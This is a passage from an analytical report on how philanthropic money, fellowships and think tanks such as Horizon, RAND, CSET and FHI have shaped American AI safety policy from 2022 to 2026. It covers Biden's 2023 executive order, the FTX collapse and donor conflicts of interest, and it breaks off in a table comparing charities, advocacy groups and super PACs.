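Remco Zwetsloot helped launch CSET and recruited staff for it. He kept meeting engineers who understood AI but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this gave him the idea for a fellowship (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). Open Philanthropy incubated the project and spent almost $3 million on the 2022 class. Zwetsloot then set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service as a separate non-profit to run the fellowship.

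For the class that starts work in 2027, the process takes about a year. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the details:

1. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and take a short paid work test. They need to know a technology well but don't need policy experience.
2. From January to March, the successful ones train part-time and online. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a memo, then spend a weekend meeting policy people in Washington.
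3. In April and May, each fellow decides which offices or think tanks to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview practice.
4. Most start in the summer. The host supervises the work and Horizon pays for it, for six months in the case of junior fellows and a year for everyone else, who may get a second term.

Fellows receive a base salary of $130,000, junior fellows $78,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000. All also get $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and help with moving costs. A congressional office therefore pays nothing for a fellow whose salary and other support total about $150,000 a year.

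In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot warned against pay high enough to attract people who would not later accept a government salary. Horizon has since become less cautious about pay. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced specialists to executive branch offices, pays at least $170,000, or at least $250,000 for senior people (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). These specialists can be useful immediately, and Horizon isn't trying to start them on a new career, but an agency could come to depend on people it can't afford to employ.

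Horizon reports that over 90% of its former fellows went on to full-time jobs in policy or government. Founders Pledge had earlier put the figure at 100%. Neither figure shows how many careers Horizon changed, because it selects people who want to work in policy. Horizon could learn more by comparing its fellows' careers with those of the finalists it narrowly turned down.

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, about 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors the filings do not name. Horizon says its donors span the political spectrum, but outsiders cannot check this for nearly half of the money.

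### Borrowing staff under the Personnel Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow an employee from a university, another level of government or an approved non-profit. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, sets out the terms:

- The person must have held a career position with the lender for at least 90 days.
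- The agency and the lender sign an agreement covering duties, length and cost. The agency may pay all, some or none of the salary.
- A loan lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more.
- Borrowed staff must follow federal conflict-of-interest law. They can't work on a matter in which they, their close family or the organisation they are connected with has a financial interest.

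The conflict-of-interest rule does not mention donors to the organization that lends the fellow. A non-profit rarely has a financial interest in a rule about AI, but its main donor may own shares in a company that does. Much of the argument about these fellowships is about this gap.

OPM also says the programme is not a way to change careers and that agencies should not offer permanent jobs to people they have borrowed. This fits poorly with Horizon's purpose, although a fellow can leave when the loan ends and apply for a job elsewhere in government. The guidance covers only federal agencies. Fellows in Congress work under House and Senate ethics rules, although press reports have often attributed all the placements to the Act.

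No one has a complete count of the AI advisers the federal government has borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covered four departments and agencies that seemed likely to use the Act often. Borrowed staff made up less than 1% of their civilian workforce in every year from 2016 to 2020. GAO also found that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lacked complete government-wide data, and OPM rejected its recommendation to collect them.

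Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an inquiry in 2024. He noted that agencies had completed more than 100 tasks under Biden's order while hiring only 150 people for AI jobs, and he suspected that borrowed staff had filled the gap. According to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he asked four agencies for documents by 15 July. His question was reasonable given the missing data that GAO had described, but he had no evidence that there were many borrowed staff.

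While Matheny worked at the White House, he used the Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, a colleague from CSET, to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university every month. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), published by the Washington Examiner in April 2026, describes the loan using papers the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

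The headline goes further than the documents, which show how Buchanan got the post and that taxpayers ultimately paid for it, but do not show CSET or Open Philanthropy telling him what to do. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

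Buchanan became known for helping to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls, and the Examiner presented this as a possible conflict of interest. But Buchanan more likely succeeded because many national security officials already wanted the controls for military reasons. The controls were also somewhat at odds with CSET's founding grant, in which Open Philanthropy had criticised the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority.

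### What the 2023 order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its most disputed part, section 4, required companies to report to the government when they were training or planning to train a very powerful general-purpose AI model. They had to describe the training, explain how they protected the model from theft and hand over the results of their safety tests. The order did not require a licence, and section 4 did not let the government stop a release.

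Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the line was $10^{23}$. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report any that could perform $10^{20}$ operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would reach the general threshold in

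$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}}=10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

At a more realistic 40% of full speed, training a reportable model would take about 29 days. The government would therefore know about any single cluster that could train one in a month or less.

The American threshold was ten times as high as the one the EU later adopted. By the approximation $C\approx 6ND$, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross it. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around $2\times10^{25}$ operations, so the order probably covered only models not yet released.

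### How much of it came from RAND?

At an internal RAND meeting in October 2023, Matheny said the organisation's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that he expected within a week. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports the remark. The remark is useful evidence because he made it before RAND had anything to defend, but chief executives tend to overstate their organisation's influence when they talk to staff.

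In December, Politico reported that a senior RAND scientist and several colleagues had given the White House substantial drafts, particularly for section 4 of the order. Cruz raised this in a letter to Matheny the following September (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed it.

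The match between the testimony and the order is weaker evidence than it seems. The White House must have been drafting the order by mid-September, so Alstott may have been recommending things that RAND had already supplied or knew were coming. Cruz was also making a political case when he presented the order as part of a plan to censor Americans. RAND's role in drafting the order is not evidence of such a plan.

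RAND gave a more modest account. According to Cruz's letter, a spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Fox News reported another statement that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements can all be true if RAND's staff wrote drafts without their president and officials treated those drafts as recommendations.

Outsiders don't have the drafts, so they can't tell whether RAND proposed the figure of $10^{26}$, how much officials rewrote, or what the White House had already decided to do. In July 2023, researchers including Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI had made a similar proposal, calling for developers of the most advanced models to register with governments and report to them. Buchanan, by then the White House's special adviser on AI, knew this field well and hardly needed RAND to tell him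 about it. RAND very probably supplied text that shaped section 4, but there is much less reason to think that the order would have had no reporting rule without RAND.

Liberty Nation repeats an AI researcher's remark to Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical help and become an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions. By that standard, most think tanks would be influence operations, since they exist partly to suggest things officials have not thought of. The secrecy about which outside bodies supplied text is harder to defend, because naming them would have let companies and rival experts examine their proposals and funding before Biden signed the order.

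### What survived the repeal

In April 2024, RAND's own researchers warned of the executive order's main weakness, that a new president could overturn it, and advised Congress to consider something more permanent. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule four months earlier but had not finished it, so the reporting duty ended with the order.

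The government's AI Safety Institute, which had been assigned many of the order's tasks, continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on security and competition. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reused the figure of $10^{26}$. Some of the export controls, which had never depended on the order, also stayed in place.

In early May 2026, Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) reported that Trump was considering an executive order that would revive parts of Biden's approach. Two weeks later, the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had helped talk him out of signing it. Direct access to the president evidently mattered more that month than years of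 placing experts in agencies and think tanks.

### The case against the fellowships

Politico began investigating this network two weeks before Biden's order, and most later criticism stems from its October 2023 article. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help him with AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows in their office. Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI developers, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

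Critics called this a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later objected that fellows were working on policies in which their funders had an interest.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon took no policy positions, left the agenda to fellows and their hosts, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He added that people who have worked at a big AI company can be among its sharpest critics. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* reports that Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied that the foundation had any say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

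The public evidence supports these replies on the question of direct instructions. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have publicly attacked the idea that AI might destroy humanity.

But a donor can influence policy without giving instructions, by deciding which kind of expert is available for free. An office that would have hired a specialist in employment law may instead take a fellow who knows about AI and biological weapons, because Horizon pays. This is the more serious version of the complaint that the network narrowed Washington's priorities. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, objected to a push to make long-term risk the only thing that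 mattered.

Not all the fellows worked on catastrophic risks. Zwetsloot's own examples of their work included checking AI tools for unfair treatment and helping to run the government's free Covid test programme. Their hosts could also get advice from elsewhere, but Matsakis found that several of the new think tanks offering it in 2023 were linked to effective altruism, and some shared Open Philanthropy as a donor. A senator's aide who checked a Horizon fellow's view with two of these think tanks might wrongly think that three independent experts agreed.

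No study seems to have compared offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one and didn't, which would help show whether fellows change what an office does. Comparing all offices would be misleading because those that ask for an AI fellow are already interested in AI. The closest thing to evidence that a fellow influenced legislation involves Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. The Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill and got no answer.

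Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing system, which "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and leave smaller developers alone.

Who is right depends on the threshold and on how long it stays fixed. In 2023 only a handful of companies could afford a training run of $10^{26}$ operations. But if such a run costs $200 million and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same run would cost $12.5 million after a decade, and a rule written for the largest companies would apply to medium-sized firms. Biden's order let the Commerce Department change the threshold, which would have dealt with this problem if officials had updated it often enough. The order also did not involve licensing,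 so Raji's objection applies better to Blumenthal's plan.

Companies with a more obvious stake also paid for fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. In December 2023 Politico reported that the AAAS had sent six AI fellows to Senate offices with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Two of them worked for Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, members of Schumer's team who already had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes an earlier case, in which the philanthropic body of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office.

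The companies that sponsored AAAS fellows would have to obey any law those fellows helped to write. Judged by who stood to gain, the AAAS arrangement was therefore at least as troubling as Horizon's. AAAS had some protection against sponsors' influence because it was a long-established society with many funders, and its fellowship was older than the companies' interest in AI policy. The arrangement received less attention than Horizon's, perhaps because company money is common in Washington and a movement worried about human extinction is more newsworthy.

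The simplest way to keep outside money from shaping the advice is for Congress and the agencies to pay for their own experts. Zwetsloot agreed that the government needed this expertise permanently and that fellowships were not a long-term solution. In the meantime, each office could publish the names of its fellows, who pays them and who funds the payer, at almost no cost.

### Is the Centre for the Governance of AI a foreign agent?

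On 21 November 2024 Cruz wrote to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, arguing that the Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The Act requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign interests to disclose what they do and who pays for it. The Centre was based in Britain but also worked on American policy.

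The legal test has two main parts. First, someone must be an agent, meaning that they act on the orders, requests or direction of a foreign principal, or of a body that a foreign principal controls or largely finances. Second, the agent must do certain things for the principal inside the United States, such as trying to influence government policy or public opinion about that policy.

Cruz drew good evidence of the Centre's political activity from its own annual report. The Centre had commented on proposed federal policies, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and sent staff to meet policymakers in Washington. That week it was also hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

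The evidence of agency was much weaker. Cruz pointed to the conference and to joint research with the British institute, but organisations can work together without one directing the other. He could instead have argued that the Centre was the foreign principal, because the Act counts an organisation based abroad as one even if no government controls it. The Centre's American subsidiary or staff might then be its agents. Cruz seems to mix up these two theories. His letter describes the Centre as the principal but concludes that the Centre should register, although the Act requires agents to do so.

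The Act exempts scholarly and scientific work, but only for people who do nothing else that counts as political activity. Cruz cited a 2023 opinion in which the Justice Department read the exemption this way. On that reading, the exemption would not cover a research institute that also recommends policies to officials, as nearly all the institutes in this field do. It might also not cover a foreign university whose staff regularly brief Congress.

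Registering would have required the Centre to make regular public filings and given it a label that might make officials reluctant to meet its researchers, but it could have continued its work. A spokesperson told Reuters that the Centre was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required.

Cruz asked for the Justice Department's documents by 12 December 2024. Garland left office the next month, and in February 2025 his successor, Pam Bondi, limited criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. No finding against the Centre appears to have become public.

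## Dependence on donors and universities, 2020–2026

The Centre for the Governance of AI could call itself strictly independent in 2024 because it had left Oxford in 2021. It began as a team inside FHI and grew into FHI's largest. According to Sandberg, the team left to escape restrictions from the philosophy faculty's administration, and then did very well on its own. The rest of FHI stayed at Oxford and closed in April 2024, although it had received more money than it could spend.

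### How FHI closed with money unspent

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the faculty's history, and FHI was free to choose its own research. Sandberg's figures show how the sources of money changed:

| | 2005–2016 | Major grants, 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest source | Oxford Martin School, 60% | Open Philanthropy, about 85% |
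| Other sources | Amlin, 20%; private donors, 20% | European Research Council, about 8%; Future of Life Institute, about 7% |
| Total | About £4.2m | About £17.5m |

The later shares are approximate because they depend on 2015 exchange rates and leave out small gifts. FHI's new main funder supplied an even larger share of its income than the previous one had.

Open Philanthropy remained a donor to FHI, but in 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, which left a large part of the £13.3m unspent. FHI had around 40 staff just before the pandemic. By June 2022 its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

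Even approved money was hard to use. After both the funder and the university had agreed to one small grant, FHI's staff exchanged 308 emails to get it paid into their account. Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid forecasting project at FHI, found philanthropic money to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave, but the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, and the extension never happened.

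FHI asked Open Philanthropy to make the case for more autonomy to Oxford's vice-chancellor, but staff told Ough that this was badly received. James Martin had much more to bargain with than a donor who supports one small institute. His gifts to Oxford came to more than £70m, then the largest benefaction in its history, but he had died in 2013.

FHI also caused some of its own problems. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thought this set FHI back by about a year.

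In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish a 1996 email in which he had called black people less intelligent than white people. He published it himself with an apology. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts.

Oxford has never publicly explained the closure in detail. In a statement to Ough, the university mentioned regular reviews of how it organises research and recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom said the university had told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had played no part, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

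Sandberg blamed "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but admitted that FHI put too little effort into university politics, made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and somewhat failed to replace its informal structure as it grew. Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that being uncooperative repeatedly did FHI serious harm. Nearly all the detail comes from former FHI staff, and the faculty's chair declined to comment, so the administrators might tell a different story. The admissions are the most credible part of the record because FHI's staff had nothing to gain by making them.

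Faculty hostility does not fully explain FHI's closure either. The Global Priorities Institute, another young institute that studied large questions, was still running in the same faculty when FHI closed. Ough described it as less zany than FHI and easier for academics to recognise as scholarship. Bowerman, who had been FHI's assistant director, told him that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The Oxford Martin School had asked FHI how its research might change the world, but the faculty, which controlled FHI's appointments, judged research by other standards.

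### A donor goes bankrupt

For a few months in 2022, the field seemed to have found a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. By June, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, an average of about $500,000 each. By September it had awarded $160 million, Jeremy Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*.

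FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's team resigned the same day and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many grants. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The effects on recipients varied:

| Recipient | Sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica, a news organisation | $5 million, from another Bankman-Fried foundation | It had received the first instalment, and the foundation put the rest on hold |
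| Our World in Data, a research publisher | $7.5 million offered | Its trustees had the donor checked and refused the money |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $13.9 million | Its parent charity repaid what it had received from FTX in 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | FTX's new managers sought records of the payments |

FTX requested the Center for AI Safety's records on 25 October 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The next day, Sunak quoted the Center's sentence about extinction in his speech on AI.

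Besides losing promised grants, recipients risked having to return money they had already spent. American bankruptcy law lets an estate sue to recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed. The Future Fund was nine months old, so all its grants fell within that period. A charity that had spent $800,000 of a $1 million grant could face a claim for the full $1 million with only $200,000 of it left. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* described recipients who feared such claims and others who wondered whether they could ethically keep the money.

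Effective Ventures, the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, repaid all $26.8 million that its British and American charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was $4.2 million, according to a Charity Commission passage that the forum user habryka quoted. Lightcone, which runs the web forum LessWrong, had spent almost all of its roughly $4 million from FTX. Lightcone says it offered FTX's bankruptcy estate a large share of its remaining assets and that the estate refused.

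Some disputes continued into 2026. In January the FTX trust appealed against a ruling that let a former employee direct $650,000 of bonus pay to a non-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026).

Effective Ventures hired a law firm, which found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud, but the charity did not publish the details. The more general risk of losing major donors was known, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had listed it as significant in its filings. Our World in Data's refusal shows that a recipient could check a donor and turn it down, although its director, Max Roser, did not tell Kahn what the checks had found.

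The Future Fund also kept little separation between the people who gave its grants and those who received them. It awarded $15 million to Longview, which advises donors and listed the Fund's chief executive and Will MacAskill, an adviser to the Fund, among its own advisers. MacAskill had co-founded the effective altruism movement, and the Fund gave generously to the charity that promotes it.

Effective Ventures afterwards tightened its checks on donors, hired more lawyers and began turning its projects into separate legal entities. Legal separation limits how far one project's debts can threaten another, but it does not stop several projects from depending on the same donor. The loss of Bankman-Fried as a donor made Open Philanthropy more important.

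### Who set the field's assumptions?

A year before FTX collapsed, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER criticised the effect of steady funding on the field's ideas. Their paper, *Democratising Risk* (2021), argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built its own values into the study of existential risk.

They called these values the "techno-utopian approach" and identified three parts. Transhumanism is the hope that technology will produce beings with much longer and better lives than ours. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should seek the greatest total wellbeing, so creating more happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what people do now.

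The argument then goes as follows:

1. Bostrom's widely used definitions count a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies.
2. On that definition, humanity could live fairly and sustainably for a billion years and still suffer one, because it never developed the most advanced technology.
3. Few people are likely to accept this. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men.
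4. Researchers who use the definition therefore bring a minority's morality into what looks like neutral risk analysis, and may use it to justify dangerous measures.

Cremer and Kemp accepted that an unpopular moral view might still be correct. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of an ideal future, use methods from other fields of risk assessment, and let the public deliberate about policy.

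Their point about the definition is strong, but how much the definition affects the advice governments receive is less clear. Nearly every moral theory gives people a reason to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and officials could adopt the proposals in *Future Proof* without holding any view on posthuman life. Values matter more when a donor chooses between causes. By December 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on AI risk, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for global catastrophic risks. But a donor could favour AI simply because it thought AI was the most likely cause of disaster.

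Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*. She wrote that more than 20 people had reviewed the paper and that the published text was its 28th version. By her account, some senior scholars tried to stop publication and told her and Kemp privately that criticising central figures could cost them and their institutions money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. She added that she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified.

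Funders replied quickly in the comments under the post. MacAskill offered to pay for detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another funder promised that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions. A third wrote that whoever had predicted that funders would be angry "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

Other readers criticised the paper itself. One thought it covered too much and ignored obvious replies, such as the case for speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones. Another objected to its treatment of Bostrom's paper on worldwide surveillance. Bostrom had discussed surveillance as a response to a hypothetical danger and warned that despots could abuse it. Cremer replied that what mattered was how policymakers would read such work.

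The funders' promises are evidence of their intentions, but they don't refute Cremer's account. Researchers who expect punishment may never write the critical paper or apply for the grant, and funders can't see work that nobody submits. However, the evidence of pressure consists of private conversations that outsiders can't check, and the scholars who gave the warnings may have misjudged the donors. The paper did come out, and Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, republished it as a book chapter. A fair test would compare the later funding of critics with that of equally productive colleagues, but the field has few open critics.

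More donors would help, as commenters on both sides agreed. They would help less if they all trusted each other's judgement, because one rejection would then tend to lead to others. Cremer had proposed to "break up" a private foundation, and one commenter asked how anybody was supposed to do that. This practical objection is hard to answer, because Cremer and Kemp could persuade donors to share control of their money but could not force them to.

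### The argument about insularity

Ahmed and four colleagues from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, later examined how the AI safety community reproduces its ideas. They treated the community as an "epistemic culture", meaning a group with shared habits for deciding what counts as knowledge.

Ahmed and colleagues found that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. They open with an invented student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety research on the community's forums in the evenings. The community has given the student their worries, career plan and reading. They also concluded that the community would keep its influence after the Future Fund's collapse because its members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

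The description covers only one community by design, so it does not show that this community is more closed than others. Economists and particle physicists also have career ladders, favourite outlets and shared beliefs. AI safety differs mainly in how few funders it has and how much of its work bypasses outside review.

Transformer reported in late 2025 that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It also reported that METR had grown out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who had become head of safety at the US government's AI standards body. Christiano was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder and also funds Asterisk, the magazine that published Ough's history of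 FHI. Both magazines criticised the community, which is some evidence that the donor tolerates criticism. Their funding also shows how hard it is to find well-informed observers whom the donor does not fund.

Insularity saves time, but it also means that a shared mistake may last longer. Someone who already knows an applicant can decide faster, and Apollo's chief executive complained that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. When the machine learning professor David Krueger asked safety researchers why they avoided ordinary academic venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

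In July 2026 *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* added a small measurement. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University checked ten papers on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. When a researcher finds zero cases among $n$ papers, one standard method (the Wilson interval) puts the upper end of the 95% range for the true share at

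$$\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2}=\frac{3.84}{13.84}\approx 28\%$$

The practice is therefore probably uncommon, though the result rests on one person's reading of ten papers. Navaie did not assess a matching sample of other AI research, which may do no better. He proposed a code under which researchers would document safety claims well enough for outsiders to check them. Donors could enforce some of this cheaply by setting aside part of each grant for a team with no ties to the original one to check its claims.

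### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to bring in more money from other donors. It kept the same mission but wanted to make it easier for them to find good causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) described the organisation as a funder and adviser that works with many donors.

This has diversified funding unevenly. Outside donors had already given more than $300 million on Coefficient's advice, but mostly for global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. AI safety still depended heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna. New donors who follow Coefficient's recommendations would also add more money than independent judgement, and would share its mistakes.

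Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, while his money was paying for policy experts in Washington. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, the Washington Examiner reported.

Since the transfer, Moskovitz no longer stands to profit from these shares if a policy favours Anthropic. This largely answers the suspicion that he was paying for regulation to make money, at least for his conduct since 2025. It doesn't settle complaints about earlier years, when he owned the shares himself.

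It also leaves the charity with a conflict of interest. If the stake doubles in value, the charity has another $500 million to give away, more than twice what Coefficient had spent on advanced AI in about two years. A law that held Anthropic back could therefore shrink the fund that supports people who advise on such laws. The charity could end this conflict by selling the shares on a fixed timetable. Until then, it could keep the staff who choose AI grants out of decisions about the stake and publish the rules for doing so.

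Selling shares would not remove personal ties. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Friendship and shared beliefs can influence a grant-maker who owns no shares. Disclosure and recusal from particular decisions help, but neither ends the relationship.

A larger version of the problem is coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated their pledges at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient had given in its history. The estimate assumed that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company. By June 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune (2026).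 If the founders' shares of the company stayed the same, the pledges would come to

$$7\times0.018\times0.8\times\$965\ \text{billion}\approx\$97\ \text{billion}$$

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Even a small part would end the field's reliance on Moskovitz, but institutes that accepted it would depend on people who run Anthropic, one of the companies the institutes are supposed to scrutinise. Moskovitz was an investor in Anthropic but did not run it.

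### Which arrangements lasted?

| Institute | Host and money | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Mostly one military client at first | It needed a new role in the 1960s | It found other clients and survived |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Congress | A new majority cut its budget in 1995 | It closed |
| FHI | Oxford, mostly one donor | The faculty froze hiring and fundraising | It closed |
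| CSET | Georgetown, almost entirely one donor | Its founding director left in 2021 | The donor renewed its support |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | FHI, then its own organisation | It left Oxford in 2021 | It grew |

FHI and CSET offer the most useful comparison. Both belonged to a university and relied on Open Philanthropy, but only FHI closed. CSET is part of Georgetown's school of foreign service, where briefing officials is ordinary work, while FHI had to justify its work to a philosophy faculty. What each host considered a good result probably mattered more to the institute's survival than the number of donors. These are only a few well-known cases, however, and small institutes that ran out of money quietly have left much less of a record.

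Cambridge's centres also outlasted FHI. In 2023 the university grouped CSER with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. Cambridge had earlier used CSER's policy work in its submission to the national research assessment, so it stood to gain from work that Oxford's philosophers found hard to value. But even with a supportive university, a centre has to persuade new funders when its founding grant ends. The Leverhulme Centre began in 2016 with a ten-year grant of £10m.

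An institute with several donors is more likely to lose one of them, but much less likely to disappear because one person's business fails. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. An institute with one donor has a 10% chance of losing everything. With four equal and independent donors, the chance of losing at least one rises to 34%, but the chance of losing all four falls to one in 10,000. The institute with four donors must spend more time raising money, and it may drift towards subjects that all four like, as Hudson and the Copenhagen institute had reason to do.

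An institute with one donor can still protect itself by keeping a year's spending in reserve and agreeing with its host in advance of any quarrel on how it could leave and take its grants with it. FHI's senior staff discussed moving to another department, joining a college or leaving Oxford, but they valued the university's name and never left. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

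## Campaigns for laws and money in elections, 2023–2026

Most research institutes in the United States are charities. Tax law lets them lobby only a little and bars them from taking part in elections. These limits hardly mattered while the institutes mainly advised officials, but they matter when institutes seek new laws. Laws are much harder to undo than executive orders such as Biden's on AI, which Trump repealed with one signature. From 2023, some AI safety groups worked through separate organisations that could campaign for laws. By 2026, some of the field's donors were also paying for election advertisements.

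### What a charity, an advocacy group and a super PAC may do

American groups mostly use three legal forms: charities, advocacy groups and super PACs. The technical names for the first two come from section 501(c) of the tax code. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Super PAC |
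|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Not its usual work |
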